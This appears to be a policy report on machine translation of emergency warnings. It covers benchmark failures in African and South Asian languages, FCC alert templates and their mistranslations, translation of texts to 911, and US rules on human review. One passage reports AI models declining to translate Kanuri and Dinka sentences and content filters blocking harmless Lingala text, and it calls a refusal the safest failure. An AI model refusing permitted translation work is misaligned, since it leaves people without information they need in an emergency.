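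Gemini returned nothing for 79% of the sentences in Kanuri and 55% of those in Dinka. Claude declined to translate 37% of the Kanuri sentences and 45% of the Dinka ones, sometimes explaining that it lacked reliable knowledge of the language. A refusal is the safest of these failures, as it was with Météo. But Claude was inconsistent: it declined only 4% of the sentences in Nigerian Fulfulde, and one of the translations it produced repeated the same syllables again and again.

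Invented text is more dangerous. The researchers checked translations into English for it and found it most often in those from the languages with the lowest scores. Gemini turned a Dinka sentence about antiseptic soap into an instruction to kill people. GPT-4o translated the Fulfulde for "since you have a fever" as a request to prepare a mat for prayer.

Better translations had fewer errors of this kind, but the remaining ones were easier to believe. When translating an Oromo sentence about animals and the virus, GPT-5.4 changed pigs and ducks to sheep and donkeys. Gemini translated a Lingala statement that pregnant women were "not eligible" as "not permitted to enter". On a notice about a clinic or shelter, that error could stop a pregnant woman from going in.

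OpenAI's content filters blocked 27% to 28% of the Lingala sentences that the three GPT models translated into English, and 18% of the Luganda ones, sometimes flagging them as hate speech. It is unclear whether the filters blocked harmless translations by mistake or caught offensive mistranslations. When the researchers left out the blocked sentences, GPT-5.4's chrF++ score for Lingala into English rose from 39 to 51. Gemini and Claude did not have this problem.

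The published blocking rates cover only translation into English, so they are most relevant to an agency reading messages from the public. An agency sending warnings would have to find out separately whether the filters block words such as "attack" or "bodies" in its own texts.

### Scores that changed from year to year

Bansal and colleagues translated the same sentences with Google's and Microsoft's systems in 2023, 2025 and 2026. The table shows four of the largest changes in chrF++ scores, with the result under the usability rule in brackets.

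| System and direction | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Somali to English | 57.5 (usable) | 37.1 (unusable) | 59.4 (usable) |
| Microsoft, English to Somali | 53.0 (borderline) | 53.0 (borderline) | 44.9 (unusable) |
| Microsoft, English to Pashto | 46.6 (borderline) | 37.8 (unusable) | 39.5 (unusable) |
| Microsoft, English to Hausa | 40.9 (unusable) | 52.7 (borderline) | 53.4 (borderline) |

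Google's Somali score fell by 20 points and then recovered. Its COMET score also fell in 2025, so the translations had probably become worse, not just different in wording. The researchers do not know what caused the drop. Three measurements are too few to show whether the poor translations lasted for a week or a year.

Microsoft's Somali score is more relevant to warnings because it measures translation out of English. It dropped by eight points between 2025 and mid-2026. Before the drop, an agency could reasonably have thought the score was stable, because it was the same in 2023 and 2025.

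Suppliers can replace the model behind an online service without changing the service's name. Ticona and Anastasopoulos refer to "silently updated APIs", meaning connections to outside software that the supplier can change without notice. An agency's test result applies only to the model that produced it. If an agency tested Microsoft's Somali translation in 2025, and Microsoft replaced the model before the agency used it for flood warnings in the summer of 2026, the results would not apply to those warnings. Unless the agency retested, it might first learn of a problem from a Somali speaker's complaint.

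Unannounced changes can also improve a system's translations. An agency that rejected Microsoft's Hausa translation in 2023 and never retested it would have missed a large improvement.

An agency can keep the same version by running an open-weight model, whose files it can download and store. It would then need technical staff to run the model and would not receive improvements automatically. Ticona and Anastasopoulos tested four older or smaller open-weight models in 2025 and concluded that they were still too unreliable for sending out crisis information. The models' scores were particularly low in many African languages.

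### Errors in the reference translations

All these scores depend on the human reference translation being correct. If the reference is wrong, a system can lose points for a good translation and gain them for making the same mistake.

In TICO-19, a second, independent check covered only 18% of the sentences. The reviewers found that translators without medical knowledge had sometimes misunderstood the English. They corrected the errors they found, but similar ones may remain in the other 82%. For Dinka, the project could not find enough qualified people even for the first round of editing. Some translations went through an intermediate language, such as Dari through Farsi, which could have added errors.

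Researchers have found serious faults in FLORES, another widely used benchmark, which covers more than 200 languages. Abdulmumin, Mkhwanazi and colleagues had native speakers review the benchmark's translations for *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages* (2024). In Hausa, 632 of the 997 sentences in one part of the benchmark needed correction, compared with 70 of 1,012 in the other. In Zulu, about one sentence in five needed correction in both parts.

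The reviewers suspected that software had produced many of the Hausa reference translations, because several wrong word choices matched Google Translate's. If they are right, Google's software could score well by making the same mistakes. One Hausa translation turned the name of the American organisation Planned Parenthood into the literal words for "parents" and "planned". In Northern Sotho, a sentence about a Caesarean section implied that the baby was also the patient having the operation.

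In *Languages Still Left Behind*, a native speaker of Jinghpaw, a language of northern Myanmar, judged only one of 50 FLORES translations correct and found critical errors in 13. In one of them, an English sentence about police asking protesters to move back onto the pavement became a sentence about police telling people to organise the houses that blocked the way. The results were better for Japanese, which has plenty of translated text, but 16 of 50 sentences still contained errors, four of them critical. One person checked each language, so another reviewer might have given somewhat different figures.

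The same researchers further trained a translation model on Jinghpaw stories, dictionary examples and other text. Its BLEU score for translation into English rose from 17 to 23 on everyday dialogues but fell from 13 to 7 on FLORES. An agency that chose by the FLORES score would have rejected the version that translated everyday dialogues better.

These findings do not show how many of the TICO-19 references are wrong. Faulty references are unlikely to explain the worst results, since no correction to the Dinka text would turn advice about soap into an instruction to kill. Reference errors matter more when a system scores close to a threshold or two systems are a few points apart.

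### India's multilingual warnings

India's weather service uses an AI tool called Bhashini to send weather information to farmers in their regional languages, according to the Ministry of Earth Sciences (2026). There appears to be no published test of how accurate these machine translations are.

The country also has a national alert system, SACHET, which sends text messages to phones in a chosen area. It has sent more than 134 billion of them in more than 19 Indian languages, according to the trade-press article *Union home minister along with communications minister to launch nationwide mobile based*. That total counts every phone that received an alert, so it does not measure how many different texts needed translating. *India's SACHET Public Warning System* (Dixit, Bakthan and Acland, 2025) lists support for several languages among the system's design principles but does not assess how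 people respond to the alerts.

The TICO-19 results suggest which languages to test first. All seven commercial systems were usable from English into Hindi, but none was better than borderline into Bengali, Marathi, Tamil or Urdu. Bhashini was not tested and may do better or worse.

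## Phone alerts, templates and off-the-shelf translators

A national weather service can realistically test translation software separately for each language. But according to the FCC's *Modernization of the Nation’s Alerting Systems* (2026), thousands of federal, state, tribal and local authorities in the United States can send phone alerts. Few of the smaller ones are likely to have someone who can test a translator. The FCC has instead published 18 alerts that professionals translated in advance. From June 2028, phone companies that carry alerts will have to support these alerts in English and 14 other languages, including American Sign Language.

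### The limits of a phone alert

Besides the usual alert of up to 360 characters, phone companies must send a version of at most 90 for older networks. The Lower Ashby warning has 128 characters, so it fits only the first limit. Cutting the sentence about Mill Road would shorten it to 89, but readers would no longer know when the water was coming. The FCC proposed in June 2026 to retire the short version.

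GAO found that between 2019 and 2024, state and local agencies sent most of their alerts only in English. A Spanish speaker could therefore receive the weather service's hurricane warning in Spanish but the local evacuation order in English. Some of the English-only alerts may have gone to areas where few people need Spanish.

The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Seeks Comment on Implementation* (2024) counts the 8,316 phone alerts that agencies sent in 2022.

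| Type of alert | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado warnings | 2,325 | 28% |
| Flash flood warnings | 2,184 | 26% |
| Six other kinds of weather warning | 1,111 | 13% |
| Tests | 467 | 6% |
| Everything else | 2,229 | 27% |

The FCC chose its templates partly from this list, so they cover the most common alerts. These are mainly weather warnings, which Spanish speakers already receive in Spanish, so the templates help speakers of Vietnamese or Korean much more. The last row includes alerts about missing children, police warnings and local emergencies, which usually depend on details that nobody can translate in advance.

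### How a template reaches the screen

The phone stores the translated text, and the alert only tells it which text to display. The FCC's *Emergency Alert System; Wireless Emergency Alerts* (2023) and later orders describe roughly this process:

1. The agency chooses a template, such as "flash flood warning", and fills in the blanks.
2. The alert goes out with a piece of data that identifies the template.
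3. The phone finds the stored version in the language its owner has chosen.
4. It displays that version with the blanks filled in, followed by the English.

A phone displays only English if there is no template in its language. Android phones already use a similar method for earthquake alerts, showing stored text when they receive a signal from a network of seismic sensors.

The 360-character limit does not apply to the text because the phone companies do not broadcast it. The English template for contaminated tap water is more than 500 characters long and includes separate advice about ice, baby formula and pets.

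Phones will not translate what the agency types in the four blanks (its name, the place, the time and an optional web link), according to the FCC's *Wireless Emergency Alerts and the Emergency Alert System* (2025). The FCC considered translating these entries technically infeasible for now and feared that it could confuse readers, particularly in languages written from right to left. The Swiss avalanche catalogue, by contrast, contains a translation of every option a forecaster can choose.

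Leaving place names untranslated means that a name such as Shoemaker Road matches the street sign. But if the agency types a description such as "north of the river", an Arabic speaker would also see that in English, which is less useful.

The time blank could cause more serious trouble. In most templates it follows "until" and gives the end of the emergency. If the official in Lower Ashby entered 9:15 pm, when the water arrives, phones would show a flood warning that ended at 9:15 pm. In the template for hazardous materials, the same blank follows "were released at", but the FCC's rule still defines it as the time the emergency should end, so an official who followed the rule could announce a chemical leak that had not happened yet.

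The sign language templates are videos with no blanks to fill in. Phone owners have to opt in to them, and after the video the phone shows the English template with the place and time.

### An evacuation order in a template

The FCC originally proposed general templates for evacuating and for sheltering indoors. It dropped them after commenters objected that an order to leave that gave no reason would confuse people or make them panic. A few of the remaining templates, for particular hazards such as fire, also tell people to leave, but there is none for a failing dam.

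During the Maui wildfires of August 2023, the island's emergency agency sent an evacuation alert for part of Lahaina. The FCC reproduces the text, which is a good test because some of the wording in the Fire Warning template comes from it.

| Maui alert | Fire Warning template |
|---|---|
| Evacuation order | "Fire warning", with an instruction to leave |
| Kelawea Mauka subdivision in Lahaina | Fits in the place blank, untranslated |
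| "Evacuate your family and pets now, do not delay" | The same sentence, translated |
| A shelter is open at Lahaina Civic Center | No blank for it |
| Driving may be difficult; watch for safety personnel | Similar advice, translated |
| No end time | Has a blank for an end time |

The most important sentence keeps its meaning in all 13 written languages, so a reader of any of them would know to leave. The template also includes a warning that anyone who stays could be trapped or killed.

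The most important detail lost is the shelter's address. Some of the Spanish speakers interviewed after Hurricane Milton had stayed at home partly because they were unsure about shelters. The agency could put the address on a web page and link to it in the alert, but somebody would have to translate the page, and readers would need a working connection. The agency could also send a second alert in its own words, but speakers of most languages would receive it in English or in whatever translation their phone produced.

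The FCC left out the word "order" so that officials could advise people to leave without legally closing an area. The city of Berkeley objected that in California an evacuation "warning" means people should prepare to leave, and predicted that no official in the state would use the template. The FCC replied that under California's definition, people who need more time should leave at once. That is correct, but the template's instruction to leave applies to everyone. Agencies can still write their own alerts.

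The Flash Flood Warning template fits Lower Ashby less well. It advises people not to travel unless they are escaping an area that may flood. Residents of Mill Road are doing that, so they could reasonably drive across the bridge. The template has no blank for "on foot" or for a closed road.

### Mistakes in the published templates

A professional translation company produced the templates. The FCC then invited public comments, sought out language teachers and community organisations, and had the company assess their suggestions. The versions in the Federal Register of 10 December 2025 and the FCC's *Required Multilingual Wireless Emergengy [sic] Alert Templates* (2025) still contain mistakes that could matter in an emergency.

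| Template | English | Published translation, in English | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane, storm surge | Issued up to 36 hours before hazardous conditions | Issued at least 36 hours before | French |
| Earthquake | Drop | Put down everything in your hands | Chinese |
| Earthquake | Drop | Lie down | German |
| Earthquake | Hold on | Wait | Portuguese |
| Hazardous materials | If driving to evacuate area | If you drive into an evacuation area | German |
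| Tornado warning | Tornado warning | Tornado emergency; a tornado has been detected | Spanish |
| Boil water | Do not use ice made with unboiled water | (missing) | Haitian Creole |

The French error is probably the most dangerous. A family that received the warning eight hours before a hurricane would read that they had at least a day and a half. The sentence is fluent and plausible, and only someone who could read the English underneath would be able to correct it. This critical error appears in both the hurricane and the storm surge templates.

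The earthquake template is only a few words long, so readers have little context for working out what a mistranslated verb means. Professionals translated it, but they had trouble with "drop", as ChatGPT did in the Australian earthquake guide. The Chinese for "hold on" is closer to "hang in there". A reader who follows the message by putting down what they are carrying, taking cover and staying brave may still be safe under a table, but someone who has never practised the drill would not learn to get down on hands and knees or grip the table leg.

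The Spanish tornado template, by contrast, overstates the danger. The National Weather Service had asked the FCC for two levels so that "emergency" could mark the greatest danger, but the printed Spanish text for both levels reports an emergency and a detected tornado. The Spanish flash flood warning has a similar fault. Taking a tornado warning too seriously is unlikely to kill anyone, but people may come to distrust an alert that repeatedly reports tornadoes nobody has seen.

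Some of the mistakes look like leftovers from earlier drafts. The FCC changed "Urgently complete efforts to protect life and property" to "Take steps" in the English hurricane template, but the Haitian Creole version still includes the instruction to hurry. The FCC also removed the end time from the template for 911 emergency number outages, because officials seldom know when service will return, but the Arabic and Tagalog versions still have a blank for it. Unless the phone companies plan for this, those readers could see "until" followed by nothing.

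Public comment was a weak check on the translations. Every commenter on the Haitian Creole templates approved them as written, and nobody commented on the Portuguese or Arabic ones. The FCC treated the lack of complaints as a reason to adopt those versions with only minor changes. The FCC does not describe asking readers what they would do after seeing a template, which might have quickly exposed the problem with "drop" in the Chinese template.

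An error in a template reaches everyone who uses that language, every time an agency sends the alert. But the wording is the same each time, so a single correction is enough. The FCC invites petitions to amend the templates at any time. Phone companies have 18 months left before they must support the templates, which is ample time for a bilingual reader to compare each sentence with the English.

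### Languages without a template

Besides English, the written templates cover Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese, German, Russian, Haitian Creole, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese, Korean, Vietnamese and Tagalog. The FCC chose these languages by how many people in the United States speak them, not by how many of those speakers struggle with English. As a result, the list includes German and Italian but omits Somali, the only one of the weather service's ten priority languages without a template.

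Commenters asked for many more languages. The Port of Seattle suggested Somali, Amharic, Tigrinya and Oromo, among others, and New York City suggested Bengali, Polish, Yiddish and Urdu. The weather service proposed Samoan, Chamorro and Ilocano for places where many people speak them. The FCC added none, because it found no clear principle for including some and leaving out others.

This leaves out some of the people with the fewest alternatives, though it is understandable for a national rule. No commercial system that Bansal and colleagues tested was usable from English into Amharic, Tigrinya or Oromo. Italian speakers could probably manage with machine translation much more easily. A translator could produce 18 short texts in each of the three languages within days, and the FCC expected the cost of adding languages to be negligible once the system worked.

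Even when a language is supported, people see alerts in it only if they have selected it on their phones. Someone who reads Vietnamese best but keeps the phone in English will see only the English template. The FCC plans to publish a guide, in all the template languages, that explains how to change the setting.

### Live machine translation and the wait until 2028

While the FCC's public safety bureau was preparing the templates, some commenters asked it to consider machine translation, which the FCC had declined to require in 2023. The bureau answered that it had no authority to reconsider that decision and cited warnings from state attorneys general and New York City that inaccurate translations could cause confusion and panic. The FCC intends to keep examining the technology.

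Those are sensible worries, but the order contains no error rate for machine translation or for the preferred templates. It also doesn't prevent phones from translating alerts themselves, as Android's new function does. By 2028 a phone may show a professional translation of the fire warning and its own unchecked translation of the follow-up about the shelter, and readers would need a label to tell them apart.

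The FCC's bureau adopted the templates on 8 January 2025, but the Federal Register did not publish them until 10 December. The attorneys general of 19 states and New York City's chief lawyer had demanded publication in November, according to Slator's *Over a Dozen Attorneys General Call on FCC*. Phone companies have 30 months from publication to comply, so the delay moved their deadline from about July 2027 to 12 June 2028, a date the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Sets Compliance Deadline* (2026) confirmed.

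The industry had asked for up to 54 months to write standards and update phones. The FCC kept to 30 months and estimated the companies' total cost at no more than $42.4 million. Older phones may never display the templates and would show the English alert instead.

In June 2026 the FCC also asked whether alerts should carry a symbol for the type of emergency. A flood symbol would help a Somali speaker who can't read English more than an English paragraph would, though it could not show which way to go. New York City wanted the FCC to make multilingual alerts an explicit goal of the system. The FCC thought its existing goals covered this, since an alert notifies people only if they can understand it.

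Agencies can already put the template texts on their web pages without waiting for the phones, as the Pacific ADA Center's *FCC emergency alert message templates in 14 spoken languages* (2025) points out, although they should correct the French first. Other methods also matter when networks fail. The Daily Press' *Emergency agencies expand options for getting info to the public* (2026) reports that after an ice storm brought down power lines in northern Michigan, responders used amateur radio and sometimes went door to door. Going door to door also lets responders see immediately whether residents have understood.

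### Translated texts to 911

Agencies cannot write templates in advance for what frightened people will send to the emergency services, so some local agencies use general-purpose translation software for incoming messages. Court, Downing and Elsner (2026), in *LLMs in the Real World*, describe one such system at a 911 centre in Ohio that serves a city of 900,000 people.

The centre has accepted texts in English since 2019, mainly for deaf people and those who cannot safely speak. The new software detects the language of a text and translates both the text and the dispatcher's reply. Its supplier advertises 55 languages and uses Microsoft's Azure service. Two of the researchers visited in late September 2025 with colleagues who spoke Arabic and Nepali. They sent the system phrases they had prepared from real text messages, with slang, typing mistakes and mixed languages.

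Both testers had difficulties. The software supports only Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety used in news and official documents, but people usually text in their local dialect, and the different words and spellings caused translation problems. For Nepali, the software recognises only the Devanagari script, but most Nepali speakers in the area come from a Bhutanese community that texts almost entirely in Latin letters. Someone reporting a fire might type *aago lagyo*, which the software would not recognise as Nepali. The Nepali tester was unsure how to use a Devanagari keyboard.

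Messages in non-Latin scripts also reach the centre only from phones on AT&T's network, so a text in perfect formal Arabic from another network would not get through. The publicity promised that residents could text in their native language, but some of the county's most common languages are missing from the list of supported languages. The researchers had to ask the centre for that list.

Court and colleagues do not report how many test messages failed, and two testers on one day could not establish an error rate. They had no access to real emergency texts, and the service had handled too few for a statistical study. The visit still exposed problems that an ordinary benchmark would probably miss. A system could score well on edited Arabic and formal Nepali but be unable to translate the messages people in this city actually send.

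No translator checks the messages during or after the exchange. The supplier had given the centre no test results, and nobody was measuring whether the software made responses faster, which was its stated aim. Ohio has detailed rules for state bodies that buy AI, but the city had none for its own departments. The staff welcomed the researchers and answered their questions, so the problem seems to have been a lack of expertise and support rather than indifference.

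The dispatcher sees the translation beside the original text, but usually cannot read the original. The person texting does not see the translation or the detected language, and is not told that software is involved. Court and colleagues recommend showing both versions to both people. A Nepali speaker who has lived in Ohio for a few years may know enough English to notice that the translation of "my brother is not breathing" has left out the "not".

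Unlike a broadcast warning, a conversation lets a dispatcher check a strange message by asking another question or sending a crew. Dispatchers also ask people who text to phone if they safely can, and the centre provides human interpreters for calls. It used them for about 4,000 of its 670,000 calls in 2024, or 0.6%, while 6.4% of residents over the age of five speak English less than "very well". The two figures measure different things, since many of those residents can manage a short call in English or ask a relative to help, but the gap is large enough to ask whether some are not calling at all.

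Court and colleagues argue that agencies should compare machine translation with a qualified interpreter rather than with no help. That is the right comparison for anyone who can make a call, but someone hiding from an intruder cannot, and may otherwise manage only a few words of misspelt English. An imperfect translation could be an improvement on that, provided it keeps the address and the nature of the danger.

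The researchers accept that long warnings could slow an emergency exchange, and nobody has tested how much people can absorb. A short first reply that names the detected language and repeats the address in the sender's own script might be enough. If the software had mistaken Nepali for another language, the sender would find out before an ambulance went to the wrong street.

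## Rules on human review of machine translation

The Ohio city whose 911 centre translates texts had no rules of its own on buying AI. American federal law requires a person to review some machine translation, but the rule covers health programmes and does not apply to the National Weather Service. The federal policies that apply to the weather service encourage machine translation or set general safeguards for AI. They let each agency decide who reads a translation before it is published.

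### The review rule for health programmes

A regulation adopted in 2024, 45 CFR 92.201, requires a hospital or health department that uses machine translation to have a qualified human translator review it in some cases. According to eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, the government's online copy of the rule, review is required if the text is critical to a person's rights, benefits or meaningful access, if accuracy is essential, or if the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language. The rule was still in force on 20 July 2026.

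The regulations do not define "critical", but this matters little for safety instructions, because accuracy is probably essential in every evacuation notice.

According to eCFR's *Definitions*, the rule binds the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), recipients of federal financial assistance, and bodies set up under the Affordable Care Act, such as insurance exchanges. It applies only to their health programmes, but everything a state or local health agency does counts as a health programme. The table applies these definitions to some typical messages, assuming each local body receives federal assistance.

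| Message | Sender | Does the rule require review? |
|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 vaccine page | State health department | Yes |
| Notice to boil tap water | County health department | Yes |
| Evacuation instructions for patients | Hospital | Yes |
| Evacuation order for a town | County emergency office | Probably not |
| Flash flood warning | National Weather Service | No |

The rule does not cover the weather service, which belongs to the Commerce Department, because HHS is the only federal department it applies to. Forecasting also falls outside the definition of a health programme, which lists activities such as medical care, health insurance and clinical research.

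Slator's *US Endorses Post-Edited Machine Translation Obamacare Rules* reported that an earlier HHS rule accepted automated translation only if a qualified translator reviewed and edited it. When HHS proposed the current version, it cited a literature review in which every study had found unacceptably high error rates, according to Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’*. Those studies are older than the systems agencies now use, so they are weak evidence about a 2026 model translating into Spanish, though they may still be a fair guide to translation into Dinka or Tigrinya.

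A qualified translator must have demonstrated proficiency in both languages, follow translators' ethical principles, and be able to translate specialised terms without omissions or additions while preserving the tone of the original. No certificate is required, so a bilingual forecaster could qualify. The tone requirement is useful for warnings because an accurate translation can still sound less urgent than the English.

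The regulation contains no exception for urgent written messages. An unqualified adult or a child may interpret temporarily when there is an imminent threat and no qualified interpreter is available, but this exception covers only interpreting. Language assistance must also be "accurate and timely". A county that delayed a chemical leak notice for two hours while it looked for a Somali translator could meet the review requirement and still fail the timeliness requirement.

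Preparing warnings in advance would largely remove the need to review translations during an emergency. The regulation defines machine translation as automated translation without a qualified translator's help or review, so a template that a qualified translator has already approved should not need another review when the county sends it.

### The order making English the official language

Executive Order 14224, which President Trump signed on 1 March 2025, made English the official language of the United States and revoked a 2000 order that had told federal agencies to improve access for people with limited English. The new order does not require agency heads to stop producing documents in other languages, according to a passage quoted in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *EO Designating English as the Official Language of the United States*. The Migration Policy Institute concludes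 that each agency's leaders now decide how much to translate.

Attorney General Pam Bondi explained how to apply the order in a memo of 14 July 2025, *Implementation of Executive Order No. 14,224* (Office of the Attorney General, 2025). She encouraged agencies to consider which services they could provide only in English, where the law allows, and to consider "responsible use of artificial intelligence and machine translation" for the rest. The memo does not define responsible use or mention human review. Bondi asked agencies to translate "mission critical" information accurately and to note that the English version is authoritative. A flood warning should qualify as mission critical, but the memo lets each agency decide how to ensure accuracy.

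The government's earlier advice was stricter. Nextgov's *Justice pushes agencies to use AI-assisted translations, when offering them at all* (2025) cites a guide on digital.gov, a federal website for agencies, that tells them not to rely solely on machine translation and to have a competent human translator check everything. The Justice Department did not comment when Nextgov asked how agencies should limit the risks. Neither the memo nor the guide is a binding rule about review, so an agency could follow the memo and ignore the guide.

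Bondi promised new guidance for public comment within 180 days, by about 10 January 2026, but it does not appear to have come out. The weather service had put off requesting translation funds for 2026 while it waited for guidance.

The National Health Law Program points out in *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law* that the order and memo bind only federal agencies, not state or local authorities. A county that receives federal money must still comply with Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which prohibits discrimination by national origin. In 1974 the Supreme Court held in *Lau v. Nichols* that complying could require help with language. Bondi argues that *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) overturned that interpretation, and that Title VI prohibits only intentional discrimination.

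The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *President Trump and DOJ Recommended Agencies Narrow Language Access Resources* (2025) disputes this, because *Sandoval* decided that people cannot sue under Title VI over policies that merely have a discriminatory effect, and did not concern language access. The dispute is about whether a county must offer translations at all, so resolving it in favor of language access would not give a Vietnamese speaker a right to a translation that a person had checked.

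### Safeguards for high-impact AI

The policy most likely to affect the weather service's translations is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a White House budget office memorandum known as M-25-21. It required agencies to apply a set of safeguards to "high-impact" AI by 3 April 2026 or stop using it. AI is high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for decisions or actions that significantly affect human health and safety or public safety, among other things.

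Vought also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, and two come close to translated warnings. One is the safety-critical functions of emergency services. The other is translation, but only when the responses are legally binding or the exchange directly informs an agency's decision, which fits an asylum interview better than a tornado warning.

The stronger argument seems to be that weather translation meets the test, particularly when it is instant. A reader who knows no English relies entirely on the software's output to decide whether to leave, and an agency that publishes the output unread is acting on it. But the wording allows an agency to argue that translation fails the test because a forecaster decides to issue the warning and the software only passes it on.

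Agencies have used this leeway. Across the government, they reported 110 AI uses in 2025 that they had presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution found that for many of these, agencies cited the "principal basis" test, and she called the definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's policy, thought it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision at all.

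Departments have also classified translation differently. The FBI's high-impact systems include language translation, according to MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025*. The Department of Labor's *AI Use Case Inventory* lists a tool for translating documents and communications as not high-impact. Both classifications may be right, because a translation error in a criminal investigation can do more damage than one in a leaflet about workplace services.

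It is uncertain how the Commerce Department now classifies weather translation. The *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which used the categories in place before M-25-21, listed 57 uses of AI at Commerce and classed none as affecting safety or rights. If the department included the translation programme, which had published translations since October 2023, it did not consider that a mistranslated warning could affect safety.

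Epley (2025), in *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21*, reported that Commerce would follow the new definition and was considering additional criteria. The department's chief information officer must approve every AI system and record it in an inventory. The inventory is now called the Department of Commerce's *Super Intelligence Use Cases Inventory* because an order, announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on 29 September, replaced the term "artificial intelligence". If Commerce has presumed the programme to be high-impact and then decided that it is not, Vought's memorandum requires the department to publish a summary of the reasons.

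A high-impact label would not force the weather service to put a translator between the software and the public. It would have to do the following:

- test the system before use in a way that reflects real conditions, if necessary by sending texts to the supplier's software and examining the output
- write an impact assessment, have someone in the agency who did not work on the system review it, and obtain the signature of the person accepting the risk
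- monitor the system and have people review it periodically, including for changes made after launch
- train the staff who operate it and, where practicable, build in a fail-safe
- collect comments from users where appropriate.

Vought accepts in a footnote that some safety systems must act too quickly for a person to approve each action first, but the agency must still decide what other oversight is suitable. That reasoning fits a tornado warning well and would allow instant translation to continue if the weather service had tested it properly.

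The memorandum also lets a department's chief AI officer waive a safeguard that would increase the overall risk to safety or seriously obstruct critical work. It exempts pilots that are limited in scale and duration and that the same officer has certified. The weather service's translation programme is hard to describe as a limited pilot because it began in 2021 and covers dozens of offices, although the service still calls its translation website experimental.

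### Canada, the European Union and ISO 18587

Canada requires federal texts to meet the same standard in English and French. This requirement doesn't mention machine translation, but it creates pressure for human review. The environment department's interest in full automation suggests it thinks good enough software could meet the standard.

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classes AI that ranks emergency calls or dispatches emergency services as high-risk, but it does not list the translation of public warnings in that category. A separate provision requires organisations to disclose that AI generated a text if they publish it to inform the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Whether a machine-translated flood warning counts as AI-generated text is debatable.

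ISO 18587, an international standard published in 2017, sets requirements for full post-editing of machine translation and for the skills of the people who do it. It is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it compulsory. An agency could require it in reviewers' contracts, but the standard does not specify which warnings need review.

### Whether review should be compulsory

Ayvazyan and colleagues argue for human revision partly because someone has an ethical duty to take responsibility for "any errors or delays". An inquiry cannot question software, but if a named person approved a faulty Vietnamese translation, the agency can ask what that person saw and how the mistake got through. A review requirement is also easy to enforce, since an inspector who knows no Vietnamese can still check whether a translator signed off the text.

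But a reviewer who has two minutes to check and sign each warning would miss some errors, as the students correcting the earthquake guide did, and could be blamed for managers' decisions about software and staffing. Under M-25-21, the person who accepts the risk answers for the whole system, which is fairer when nobody has time to read each message properly.

The obvious objection to human review is that it causes delay. Officials from two regional offices of the weather service told GAO that only AI could provide translations effectively in real time, according to Smart Cities Dive. But review can be quick. Canada's translators had agreed to return most of the urgent jobs within two minutes.

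A rule covering several languages would need many more people. Keeping one reviewer at a desk all week takes 168 hours, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before anyone falls ill. For the weather service's five languages, the minimum would be:

*5 × 168 ÷ 40 = 21 reviewers*

The programme's entire annual contract of $600,000 would pay each reviewer less than $29,000. Agencies could share reviewers or keep them on call, which would cut the cost for Spanish. This would help less with Samoan, because it is hard to find enough qualified people.

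A badly designed rule could also leave people with less information. If an agency must review every translation but doesn't have to translate anything, the cheapest way to comply is to publish only in English. Michael Boyce, who once led a group of AI specialists at the Department of Homeland Security, told Nextgov that translation tools need testing, but that not using them also creates risks.

The time available should therefore decide when a translator reviews the text. A hurricane advisory can usually wait for a translator, so publishing it unreviewed usually saves only money. A flash flood warning cannot wait long, so a translator should approve as much of the wording as possible beforehand and check the rest immediately after release. Ayvazyan and colleagues compare this kind of choice to medical triage. An immediate check would still be too late for some people in Lower Ashby, but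 the translator could correct the Spanish for those who had not yet reached the bridge.

### What a disclaimer settles

Bondi's memo recommends a notice that English is the authoritative version, and the weather service's translations already carry one. Such a notice establishes which text prevails if the two conflict, but this is less useful during a flood than in a dispute over the terms of a benefit, where both sides can obtain the English text and argue about it later.

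A disclaimer does not remove a duty to check a translation. The health regulation has no exemption for labelled translations, so a hospital that printed "this text may contain errors" above unreviewed medicine instructions would still break the rule. Bondi asks for an accurate translation as well as a notice. A notice might help an agency defend itself in court, but it would not by itself show that it was reasonable to publish the translation unread.

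It also leaves open who must correct errors. FEMA could at least dismiss the company responsible for the Alaska documents. With machine translation, the agency chooses the system and decides to publish, while the supplier controls the model and may change it without notice. A contract can require the supplier to announce changes and correct errors within a set time, and the agency can name an official with the power to withdraw a bad translation.

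Neither measure works when a phone automatically translates an English alert. The agency does not control that software and cannot withdraw its translations. Readers may still blame the agency because its name is on the alert.

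## What error rate is acceptable and how to test for it

No weather service or emergency agency appears to have published a maximum rate of critical errors for its translated warnings. Researchers have set limits on other quantities, such as Bansal and colleagues' thresholds for average scores, which a system can pass while still making dangerous mistakes. Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, which compared software with professional translators on the written instructions that Seattle Children's Hospital gives to families going home. They decided in advance to judge the software no worse only if they could rule out a gap of 0.2 points or more on a five-point scale.

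That limit is based on comparing the software with what readers would otherwise get, which is a sensible starting point for warnings too. The acceptable error rate also depends on how much harm a wrong instruction could do.

### How often professionals make serious errors

Martos and colleagues divided 34 sets of instructions into 148 sections. Professional translators who did not know which version they were reading graded each section. The table shows the share of sections with an error that could harm the patient or impair or delay care.

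| Language | Sections, professional | Sections, software | Whole documents, professional | Whole documents, software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 12% | 24% |
| Vietnamese | 14% | 41% | 38% | 82% |
| Chinese | 20% | 52% | 59% | 88% |
| Somali | 13% | 92% | 32% | 97% |

The software was Microsoft's Azure translator, and newer systems may do better. Some of the errors would only have delayed a phone call to a doctor, so these rates include errors that would not count as critical in a flood warning. Still, an agency that demands perfection from software is setting a standard that these professionals did not meet in any language.

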